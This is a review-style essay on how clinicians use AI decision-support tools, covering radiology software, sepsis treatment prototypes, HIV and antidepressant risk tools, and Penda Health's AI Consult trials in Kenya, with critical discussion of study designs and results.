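Thirteen of the radiologists had tried AI, but only one, a self-described technology enthusiast, used it every day. Radiologists often complained that the software pointed out what they could already see, though different readers find different things obvious. Most wanted a tool to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can be fatal if untreated, but one who specialised in X-rays taken after surgery, when pneumothorax is fairly common, said such a tool would not be much use.

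The researchers asked participants how AI could help them at that moment, which invites answers involving AI. Some of the problems have simpler solutions, such as linking the PACS to the medical record, retrieving old images automatically and using the urgency field sparingly. One Danish hospital had already made second opinions much easier by adding a messaging function to its PACS.

### Configuring one system for different sites

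The same project also built a prototype, described in *It depends* (Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). The researchers held 19 sessions with 13 radiologists from seven sites in the two countries, using mock-ups and then two working versions that ran an AI model on anonymised X-rays. When the researchers asked which findings the software should detect, radiologists began their answers with "it depends". The researchers identified four technical dimensions that a site or user might need to configure.

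| Dimension | Question it answers | Why the answer varies |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | What should the AI do? | Senior radiologists wanted a check on their reports, while a junior one wanted all the information available |
| Medical focus | Which findings should it look for? | Trauma centres see more critical injuries, while private clinics see mostly normal X-rays |
| Decision threshold | How certain must it be before it marks something? | A missed pneumothorax can be fatal, while missed scarring is less urgent |
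| Explainability | How should it show what it found? | A box suits a fracture, while a heat map suits a finding spread over a large area |

A senior radiologist in Kenya said that prioritising X-rays matters more when the list is long. With five waiting, the radiologist would reach the last within 20 minutes anyway, but with 100 waiting, the last might be the critical one. If each X-ray takes four minutes, an urgent one at a random place in the list waits an average of eight minutes in a list of five and about three hours and 20 minutes in a list of 100. Prioritising therefore saves hours at a busy hospital but only minutes at a quiet clinic.

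A setting can also do harm at the wrong site. If an outpatient clinic sets the program to treat every pneumothorax as an emergency, the program could catch a collapsed lung that no doctor knew about. At a surgical hospital with the same setting, 12 of the 60 X-rays on the list might show a pneumothorax that surgeons are already treating. The program would move all 12 to the front, and a patient with an unexpected problem would wait up to 48 minutes longer. A site-wide setting can't fully solve this, because many hospitals treat both kinds of patient. The program would need information about the patient and the result of the last X-ray, which the prototype did not have.

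People at the same site may also want different settings. A senior radiologist at a large Kenyan hospital expected that managers of a private hospital would want every small abnormality flagged, for fear of lawsuits, and that this would irritate some radiologists. Another saw a reason to lower the threshold on Fridays, so that no critical X-ray would sit unread over the weekend. As with local alert thresholds for sepsis, the best setting depends on how a miss or a false alarm would affect the person who has to respond.

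Zając and colleagues recommend that users be able to adjust all four dimensions. They show convincingly that needs differ, but have less evidence that users would choose well. Radiologists found the thresholds arbitrary even after the prototype displayed an estimate of false alarms, and wanted to see the effects on real cases first. The sessions lasted two hours at most, and the study did not test whether a configured system led to better or faster reports.

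### Lung-nodule software in British hospitals

Software can fit into radiologists' work without much configuration by its users. *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* (Farič, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) is a study of Veye Lung Nodules, software that finds and measures nodules on chest CT scans. Nodules are small spots in the lung, a few of which turn out to be cancer. In 2022, the researchers interviewed 39 people: 22 clinical and imaging staff, 12 patients and five outside experts. The abstract also mentions observations, but the methods and results cover only interviews.

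The clinicians reported little disruption. Veye analysed scans in the background and put its results into the PACS beside the original images. With an earlier kind of tool, radiologists had to open a separate program, type in the patient's name and find the scan again, so many did not bother. Veye also calculated the volume of each nodule, which radiologists had previously estimated by hand or left out. One radiographer said that knowing the volume could spare some patients an unnecessary referral.

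Chest specialists used the software's measurements to recommend a specific follow-up, while general radiologists might only note that a nodule was there. Specialists had also learned that the software could miss even large masses near the major blood vessels in the centre of the chest, so they checked that area with particular care. When it marked a blood vessel as a nodule, they ignored the mark, but they worried that novices would trust such marks and call patients back for unnecessary scans. Others thought the software would help novices reach the same answer as an expert. The study included only three trainees and did not measure accuracy, so it can't show which view is right.

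Experiences also varied between hospitals. At one, a trainee on call reported urgent scans before the software had finished, so went back to the old way of measuring nodules. At another, a fault in the connection to the PACS delayed the launch by about a month. At a third, a system upgrade caused a configuration problem that made the software perform worse. The hospitals did not share figures on false alarms or missed nodules, partly because of data rules, so one hospital could not easily learn from another's problems.

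These results are evidence that clinical AI does not always fit badly, but the conditions were favourable. The developer's project manager supplied the first contacts at each hospital, 27 clinicians did not reply to the invitation, and nearly all of those who took part already used the software regularly. The developer also gave the hospitals more help than Farič and colleagues think it could sustain. The hospitals did not pay for scans during the trial, and some doubted that they could justify the cost afterwards.

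Ease of use also doesn't establish benefit. NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, covers Veye in its guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived computer-aided detection (CAD) software*. It found too little evidence to recommend such software for people whose chest scan is unrelated to suspected lung cancer, and limits its use in this group to research.

### A less welcome tool in Brisbane

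A public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, had much more difficulty with another tool for chest CT scans. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) draws on 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers there: 16 in the year before the launch, nine during an eight-week rollout and 18 in the year after. Interviewing people before the launch makes it less likely that later problems will distort their accounts of what they had first hoped for.

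Before the launch, staff hoped the tool would save time and ease their workload. Instead, it added series of images to each scan, and some staff did not know what to do with them. The software checked several organs and raised many false alarms, in one case circling faeces in the bowel. Some radiologists felt legally obliged to comment on anything that appeared on their screen, so even useless images created work. One consultant waited a few hours before signing finished reports in case the software's results came in late.

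The researchers counted the barriers and enablers (things that helped) that people described at each stage.

| | Before | Rollout | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Enablers | 18 | 14 | 33 |
| Barriers per interview | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Enablers per interview | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The number of barriers per interview peaked during the rollout and then fell, though not to its original level. The total number was highest after the rollout, when the most interviews were also held. These figures are rough because they don't measure how serious each barrier was, and mostly different people took part at each stage.

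By the later interviews, several radiologists were using the tool as a second check. One consultant usually wrote the report first, then looked at the AI's results, and rarely changed anything. Others ignored the results. Naicker and colleagues describe these as individual workarounds that kept the service running but made practice inconsistent, because each radiologist had decided alone how much attention to give the software.

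Radiologists in Britain also used their software as a second reader, so that role does not explain the difference between the two studies' findings. The British tool had one task and produced a measurement that radiologists needed, while the Brisbane tool searched more widely and gave radiologists more findings to dismiss. British hospitals also had a dedicated contact at the developer who could adjust the software's sensitivity. In Brisbane, many staff received no formal training, some radiographers did not know about the launch, and staff rotated so often that people repeatedly had to learn the tool afresh. The two studies cannot separate these causes. Recruitment may also matter, since the Brisbane study drew on a whole department, including people who had stopped using the tool.

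### When the AI disagrees with the radiologist

An AI tool that gives a second reading is most useful when it detects something the radiologist has missed, but the radiologist then has to decide which reading is right. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed how radiologists at a large American hospital made this decision in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Over ten months in 2019, they spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. The departments used AI to help detect lung cancer on CT scans, detect breast cancer on mammograms and estimate children's bone age from X-rays.

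Radiologists formed their own opinion first and then displayed the AI's result. In all three departments, the two often differed, and none of the tools gave reasons for its results. In the lung department, the software frequently marked spots the radiologist had not noted and left out nodules the radiologist had noted.

The lung radiologists regularly investigated these differences. They zoomed in on the marked area, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist was puzzled by three marks he had not expected. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. The extra checks took time, but radiologists felt more certain of their conclusions afterwards, even when they overruled the software.

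In the breast and bone-age departments, radiologists either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much thought. Attitudes to AI were similar across the hospital, and the tools all used neural networks and had strong published accuracy. The images may partly explain the radiologists' behavior. A CT scan contains hundreds of thin slices, so a radiologist who doubts one of the AI's marks can look at the same spot in many ways. A mammogram or an X-ray offers less to examine, so it is harder to work out why the software disagrees.

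Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists used AI results, but didn't measure whether investigating those results made diagnoses more accurate. Radiologists may reasonably ignore a poor tool or save time by accepting a good one's results. But those who do either out of habit may not notice when the tool's performance changes.

One response is to stop asking AI and radiologists to judge the same image. According to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol want a clear division of roles. The head of radiology at the Kenyan hospital with the backlog had suggested a partly similar arrangement, in which AI would sort the X-rays, junior radiologists would confirm the ones that looked normal, and senior radiologists would read the rest.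 This was only meant to clear the backlog, because juniors who saw mainly normal X-rays would not learn to recognise disease.

### The costs of configurability

These studies give good reasons to let hospitals adjust their software, but adjusted versions need testing. In *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, a four-year evaluation, radiologists wanted local testing before they would trust the product. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends that hospitals test a tool on their own past images, introduce it in stages, assess its value and then keep monitoring it.

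The first of these steps can be demanding for a rare finding. Suppose a hospital wants to know a tool's sensitivity for pneumothorax to within five percentage points, and the true figure is about 90%. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

If one X-ray in 200 shows a pneumothorax, the hospital needs about 27,600 X-rays to find 138 cases. At 50 X-rays a day, that takes about 18 months. Searching old reports for known cases is quicker, but it leaves out those that radiologists missed, which matter most for a second reader.

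Once a hospital has such a collection, changing the threshold takes little work. The hospital can run the model once, save the scores and calculate the misses and false alarms at any threshold. Adding a new finding takes more work because it requires new cases. A software update requires another run because the new version may give the same image a different score, and an old threshold may then produce far more or fewer marks. If 20 hospitals use 20 different settings, the developer has 20 sets of results to check after each update. Regulation can add to the work. When Lebovitz and colleagues did their fieldwork, a developer in the United States needed new approval before releasing an updated version of a clinical AI system.

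Installing even a standard product at many sites takes effort. *Early NHS rollout of chest AI reveals complex slow progress* describes an evaluation of 12 imaging networks, covering 66 NHS hospital trusts, in which procurement and preparation fell behind schedule. Extra settings would give each site more decisions to make before starting.

Individual settings also make care less consistent. If two radiologists share a worklist but use different thresholds, the software may mark a faint nodule for one and not for the other, so the patient's follow-up could depend on who was working that day. A fixed tool does not prevent such variation. Radiologists in Brisbane still introduced it by ignoring the results, checking them selectively or waiting for them. A hospital can at least record a setting and review its effects, which is much harder to do with a private habit.

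As a reasonable compromise, each department could choose from a few tested configurations, and individual radiologists could control only how and when the results appear. If sites of the same type do work alike across countries, as Zając and colleagues found, developers might not need a separate configuration for every hospital. One tested at several small general hospitals could serve many others after a shorter local check. This would particularly help sites with a single radiologist, who has no colleague on site to consult and little time to test software.

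## Clinicians thinking aloud with prototypes

In a think-aloud study, clinicians use a prototype to work through written or past cases and say what they are thinking as they go. This can show why a radiologist rejects a mark on a scan, for example, which an observer often has to guess. The researchers record the sessions and label each suspicion, doubt and plan in the transcripts, along with what was on the screen at the time. Every participant sees the same cases, so differences between their decisions can't come from the patients. Because no one is being treated during the study, bad advice from the untested tool doesn't harm patients.

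Think-aloud studies also remove much of what makes clinical work hard. The sessions for *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) took 12.6 hours, including closing interviews, and covered 96 decisions, or about eight minutes each. Doctors in the Pinggu clinics had two to four minutes per patient, and other patients interrupted them. Participants also can't examine the patient and aren't responsible for the outcome. Invented cases can be particularly unconvincing. Parsons and colleagues mention a study of a tool for heart-pump decisions in which clinicians responded to the synthetic patients with a "long, awkward silence".

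### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 24 intensive care clinicians from one large American hospital system: 15 senior physicians, three physicians in specialist training and six advanced practice providers (a group that includes nurse practitioners). The researchers used newer hospital records to rebuild the AI Clinician, the program that learned to treat sepsis by being rewarded when patients survived. Each participant then decided whether to change the fluids and vasopressors given to four real patients from those records.

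Participants saw no advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. The third patient came with a chart of the measurements that had most influenced how the program classified the patient, and the fourth came with scores for five possible treatments. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the program's recommendation differed from what doctors had usually done for similar patients, so the study can't show how often clinicians would generally agree with it.

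Participants made the same choice as the program 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't. Over the 72 decisions made with advice, that is a difference of about six. The transcripts show more variety than these figures do.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts, and changed or delayed others |
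| Consider | 3 | Either followed it completely or overruled it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

The advice had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions, and even the negotiators made half of theirs without it. Seniority did not explain who used the advice. Both clinicians in the "trust" group were senior physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored it.

One negotiator agreed with the program's advice to give a patient fluids and was happy to let it set the amount, because that left one less decision to make. Another would have started the fluids but waited a couple of hours before adding the vasopressor, in case the fluids were enough. Negotiators rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, while the other participants rated it 2.8.

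Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate use, because clinicians could override part of the advice when they had a reason to. But the program scores each combination of fluids and vasopressors as a whole. Suppose it gives 80 points to increasing both, 76 to increasing neither and 70 to increasing fluids alone. Accepting the fluids and postponing the vasopressor feels like a compromise, but it has the lowest score of the three. A doctor could see this from a chart of the alternatives but not from a written recommendation. The doctor may still be right, since nobody had tested the program's scores on patients in care.

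### Why the program recommended tiny doses

For a 39-year-old woman with diabetes, the program recommended a vasopressor and 75 mL of fluid over four hours. "To me that's like sprinkling water on her," one physician said. Guidelines suggest about 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2,100 mL for someone who weighs 70 kg.

The strange dose came from how the AI Clinician simplifies its data. It sorts fluid doses into five levels with roughly equal numbers of records in each, and in most four-hour periods patients receive little fluid. Suppose the records contain ten periods with doses of 10, 20, 40, 50, 70, 80, 100, 150, 1,000 and 2,000 mL. Five groups of two have midpoints of 15, 45, 75, 125 and 1,500 mL. The first four levels are too small to do much for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure, and the last combines 1,000 and 2,000 mL, which a doctor might be choosing between.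 Better training would not fix this if the levels stayed the same.

The four-hour steps caused similar trouble. Clinicians found them reasonable for stable patients, but when unsure they preferred to give some fluid and check the effect within an hour or two. Several therefore put off the decision to follow the advice, which used up some of the time that a good early recommendation would have gained.

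Eight participants also expected the program to follow the guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. Some evidence favours earlier vasopressors, so the program may have been right to depart from the guidelines, but participants could not tell whether it was right or mistaken. Several said a randomised trial would persuade them. One physician would instead have been convinced by a program that matched the physician's own decisions 95% of the time. Such a program could save work, but it could improve on that physician's care in at most one decision in 20.

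### Information that fits the goal of the moment

Many clinicians already break advice into parts, so a designer could offer them the parts separately. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. A reasoning cue is a single piece of information from an AI system that may affect how someone thinks through a decision, such as a risk score, an unusual feature of the patient or the treatment other doctors chose.

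The researchers first joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals. They then held think-aloud sessions with 25 fellows, physicians in the last stage of specialist training, who each made decisions about four complicated sepsis cases. For each case, the software found the 100 most similar past patients and built the cues from their records. Each fellow had a different set of cues for each of three cases and none for the remaining case.

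The software could prompt fellows to consider a treatment just by mentioning it. One patient probably had too much fluid in his body, and every version of the software mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these versions, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them.

Another cue made doctors more willing to give fluid, although it looked like a warning. The software flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five fellows who saw this looked for more evidence, decided that the disease had resolved and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. All six fellows who saw the case without AI gave her a litre or less. A list of ways a patient was typical had no visible effect on anyone. Only five or six fellows saw each version of a case,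 so these results show how a cue can influence a decision, but not how often it would.

How useful a prediction was depended on what the doctor was trying to achieve. One fellow thought the risk of death was the right thing to predict, because nothing else matters if the patient dies. Another was thinking, "how are we going to get them off pressors?", and would have found a prediction about that more useful. Participants also said the risk of death could be more helpful at other times, such as when a patient first arrives or when the family discusses the goals of care.

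In the first hours of sepsis, doctors largely follow a protocol, so an AI cue can do little to change their decisions. Days later, they may have to decide which of several treatments to withdraw first, and the guidelines are less helpful. One physician described their specialised unit as "an evidence-free zone". Doctors were more open to AI at this later stage, but many still wanted to form their own impression before seeing what the software had flagged.

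Fellows particularly liked what one called "true data", such as the outcomes of similar patients. This evidence is easy to understand but can mislead. For two of the patients, the software indicated that giving neither fluids nor vasopressors led to the best outcomes, and many fellows disagreed. Sicker patients had probably received more treatment, as in the AI Clinician's data. Suppose that, among similar patients, 3 of the 50 who went untreated died, and 13 of the 50 who were treated died. Treatment would look dangerous, even if many more of the treated patients would have died without it.

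The fellows tended to notice this problem when the result contradicted their training, but they were less critical when it seemed plausible. One fellow, for example, chose diuretics because the same kind of comparison favoured them.

### From a risk to a next step

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, found that an easily understood risk estimate could still be of little use. Between March and September 2025, they showed a prototype to 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The prototype displayed each patient's test results over time and the risk that treatment would stop controlling the virus.

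Participants gave the prototype 4.33 out of 5 for ease of use and learning, but only 3.69 for meeting their needs. One explained that the patient's viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, already showed the risk: "I need something to intervene on." The prototype gave no time frame, although a high risk of failure within a month calls for a different response than the same risk over five years. The prototype was a mock-up of three example patients with risk levels the researchers had filled in, so the study can't show whether clinicians would trust or use a working model.

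Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021), in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, went further and changed their prototype in response to such complaints. Fourteen primary care providers took part in one or both of two rounds of interviews about a tool for choosing antidepressants. The first version predicted a patient's chance of dropping out of treatment early and their chance of "stability", meaning staying on the same medicine for at least three months.

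Several providers saw ways to respond to a high risk of dropout, such as arranging an earlier phone call, increasing the dose more slowly or adding behavioural therapy. They saw no comparable response to a high stability score, and one provider feared that a supposedly stable patient might suffer side effects at home without getting in touch. Some providers did not know how to respond to the dropout score either, so the second version listed next steps beside a high score. Participants found these useful, but the study did not test whether listing them kept more patients in treatment.

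The review by Parsons and colleagues found that, across very different tools, clinicians generally responded better to specific suggestions, such as a dose or a laboratory test, than to general risk scores. An anaesthetist who saw a risk of complications, for example, wanted to know what blood pressure would reduce it. But specific suggestions can also be wrong in more ways, as with the 75 mL of fluid and the vancomycin doses that did not match what pharmacists could give.

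The threshold rule helps explain why clinicians found percentages confusing when deciding what to do for one patient. A doctor who would treat anyone with a risk above 20% gains nothing from learning that a patient's risk is 62% rather than 65%.

Developers may not notice when a tool lacks something clinicians need, because they judge their work by different standards. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result and how much weight to give it, while the experts focused more on performance measures. One expert said doctors know that a higher AUC is better, but thought most of them assume the figure applies equally to every patient.

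Clinicians need both kinds of information. A doctor may know what to do about a high score and still need to know whether the model works for people over 80. The interviews can't show how common either attitude is, since only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part. The original questions were also about what information clinicians should receive, which may have led the experts to talk about measurements.

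### What the model does not know

Clinicians in many of the studies Parsons and colleagues reviewed complained that the software lacked information they relied on, such as free-text notes, the patient's appearance or the rules of an insurance policy. In the 2023 sepsis study, 11 of the 24 participants said they would next want to gather information at the bedside. They might raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds, or use ultrasound to judge whether more fluid would help. SepsisLab suggests missing laboratory tests but not these examinations.

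For HIV care, the information missing from the model was often social. Participants told Wu and colleagues that they wanted it to include housing, insurance and family support. They said a homeless patient may have nowhere to receive medicine, and patients who fear a bill may stay away from the clinic.

Parsons and colleagues suggest that education could show clinicians that a model can be accurate without all the relevant information about a patient. This is true if other data carry the same information. For example, missed appointments might already reveal much of the risk that comes with homelessness. But a score based on missed appointments won't prompt a social worker to look for housing, so the missing information can matter for deciding how to help the patient even when it adds little to the prediction.

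For an 80-year-old who seemed unusually fit, one clinician in the Dutch interviews would enter an age of 70 to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. This could improve the estimate if the model has no other measure of fitness. If the model already uses walking speed or kidney function, the clinician may be counting the patient's good health twice. Mingels and colleagues describe this as a way of learning how a system behaves, but they did not test whether it gave better predictions. A separate field for fitness would be safer, provided the training data included it.

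Only eight of the 21 reviewed studies examined a tool in clinical use, but users of such tools, including Brilliant Doctor and TREWS, complained about missing information, as did people trying prototypes. The complaints are therefore not just a product of artificial test conditions.

The evidence for some popular features is weaker. Parsons and colleagues cite five studies as evidence of clinicians' interest in adjustable predictions, which let a user see how a different treatment or test might change the forecast. All five were studies of prototypes, and clinicians with a full ward might never use such a feature. The reviewers warn that including prototypes may have led them to overstate some conclusions. They also relied on the quotations and interpretations that earlier researchers had chosen to publish, so they could not reliably tell how common each view was.

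### When an explanation helps

Clinicians in 13 of the 21 reviewed studies wanted to know which variables most influenced a prediction, but providing this information does not necessarily change what they do. In the 2023 sepsis study, participants rated the advice 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of influential measurements than when it was only text. Their agreement with the program hardly changed, and they found the cases harder with explanations than with no AI. Everyone saw the four versions in the same order, so familiarity or tiredness could account for part of these differences.

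Participants also wanted to know why a treatment would help a particular group of patients, but the charts showed only why the program had placed a patient in that group. One physician expected the advice to depend on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, saw a measure of kidney function in the chart instead, and spent extra effort trying to work out the connection.

Explanations seem most useful when the software's prediction differs from the clinician's judgment. One of the HIV clinicians would open the explanation if the software rated a patient high-risk and the clinician did not, but would probably skip it if the two ratings matched. The primary care providers who spoke to Jacobs and colleagues saw little use for charts of influential variables during short appointments, which average 20 minutes in the United States. But when the second prototype predicted a high dropout risk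 for a seemingly healthy middle-aged woman, the providers wanted to know why. Jacobs and colleagues therefore recommend explanations on demand that show where the software's advice departs from the usual guidelines.

Suppose a doctor sees 30 patients a day, disagrees with the software about three of them, and needs 30 seconds to read each explanation. Reading all 30 explanations takes 15 minutes, while reading only the three for the disagreements takes a minute and a half. If the explanations change only one decision, and it is one of those three, the other 13 and a half minutes bring no benefit. But a doctor who reads only those three will miss errors that happen to produce the expected answer. One clinician in the review had seen a temperature recorded as 20 degrees, a mistake an explanation could expose even if the final score looked reasonable.

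In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026), 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia valued explanations mainly in complex or unfamiliar situations and expected to need them less as they got to know a system. The interviewers also showed them alerts about deteriorating patients, with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method correctly identified the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, while the second listed three other factors. Participants did not consider such conflicts a major problem as long as the alert was accurate.

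That condition is hard to apply on a ward. All the alerts in the exercise were correct, but a nurse responding to an alert on a ward doesn't yet know whether it is correct. An explanation that doesn't fit the patient may be the best available clue that the alert is false. If the alert is correct but the explanation is wrong, the nurse may examine the patient's breathing when the problem is falling blood pressure.

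Many clinicians hope that an explanation will identify a cause they can do something about. According to Parsons and colleagues, they cared less about factors they could not change, such as age. One HIV clinician said that if transport problems made up half of a patient's risk, those would be the first thing to fix. But explanation charts show how much each input contributes to the model's prediction, not how much the patient's risk would fall if someone changed that input.

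For example, missed appointments might add 20 percentage points to a patient's predicted risk of treatment failure. If the patient has no car, a free taxi could solve the problem. If the patient misses appointments because of depression, the taxi may improve attendance and so lower the predicted risk, even though the patient still isn't taking the medicine. Clinicians in three of the reviewed studies saw this problem and asked for causes as well as statistical associations. Identifying causes takes the same kind of data as comparing treatments for back pain, so developers can't meet that request by redesigning the chart.

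## Usage records, experiments and trials

Think-aloud sessions can't show whether clinicians would use a tool on an ordinary working day, or whether their patients would do better. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has evidence on both for one tool. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship and treats every kind of illness, often with no specialist to ask. One clinical officer said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

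*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda had earlier used simpler software, adding decision trees for some common conditions to its EHR in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though other quality programmes ran at the same time. Many conditions had no decision tree.

### A tool that waited for a click

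In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult. When a clinician pressed a button, the software sent the notes from the current visit to GPT-4, which returned a long review, a short review or a treatment plan, whichever the clinician chose. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of all 258,106 visits from February to the start of October. Clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of these visits, and the share rose from 4% to 47% over the period. The short review, which Penda had added after clinicians complained that the answers were too long, made up 61% of requests, and the long review made up 15%.

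The researchers also studied 42 staff members, 26 of them clinical officers, through interviews, walk-throughs of the consultation and group discussion. Clinicians mostly used the tool for difficult or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. That saves time, but it means the tool can't catch mistakes in cases that clinicians wrongly think are simple. Obong'o and colleagues therefore advise developers to look for alternatives to tools that clinicians must actively consult.

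Clinicians rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The ratings are weak evidence about the unrated answers or about clinicians who never pressed the button. One clinician had noticed patients becoming more satisfied, but the monthly satisfaction score was 73% in February, 70% in June and 78% in September, at most a slight upward trend. Comparing visits with and without the tool would not reveal its effect, because clinicians chose to use it for harder cases.

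Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen answers and found none that were unsafe. It also found many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct advice.

### A tool that checks every visit

Penda's new version, from January 2025, runs without a click. Each time a clinician leaves a completed section of the record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns green, yellow or red. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

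The team first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change the plan. Checking after each section solved this. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning appeared. In another version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the half-written next section, which could produce another red alert.

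The team also adapted the tool to what the clinics could do. At first, it gave too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history. The details were reasonable to ask for, but recording them all would have changed the clinicians' routine too much, so Penda relaxed the standard while keeping the red alert for missing vital signs. After feedback from clinicians, Penda also stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics don't offer, a fault that Brilliant Doctor had in Pinggu. Because the tool uses a general language model, Penda could make these changes largely by rewriting its instructions.

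The team watched clinicians at work and found that answers arrived too late when many people used the tool at once, a problem that testing had missed. Engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also valued speed over the better answers that slower reasoning models might give.

Some clinicians used to write their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the AI's advice came too late. Penda coached them to write the notes during the visit.

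### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits in the study, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

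The first two columns of figures in the table come from Korom and colleagues. The last two are approximate error rates calculated from them.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits needed to avoid one error | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
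| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

By the panel's standard, nearly half of the visits still had a treatment error when the clinician had the tool.

The physician panel saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the measured improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, where raters depend most on what the clinician wrote down. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. A language model may rate notes more highly when a related model helped shape them.

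Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients responded. All the clinicians who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave.

OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians on the panel. Several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Hiding the groups from the raters protects against some bias, but the company had an interest in the result.

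### What the coaching added

In the first month, the automatic tool changed less than Penda had hoped. Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The software also checked the notes of clinicians who couldn't see its alerts, so the managers could calculate the rate for both groups. The rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts.

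Penda began a campaign in March. At each clinic, a respected colleague coached the others, and teams discussed real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care. Managers sent clinicians their individual rates and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them. The "left in red" rate then fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that triggered any red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were improving their own practice. The clinicians may also have learned which omissions set off a pop-up.

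The comparison group makes it unlikely that a general change across the clinics explains these results. But Penda had spent the first month making the tool faster and adjusting its alerts, and clinicians were getting used to it. Since every clinician with the tool got the coaching at the same time, the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effects of these other changes.

### A trial that measured patients' health

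Four days after that study ended, a randomised trial of the same tool began at all 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Some of the authors work for Penda, but none are from OpenAI.

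The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and persistent symptoms. It occurred in 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and in 94 of the 4,654 other patients (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures.

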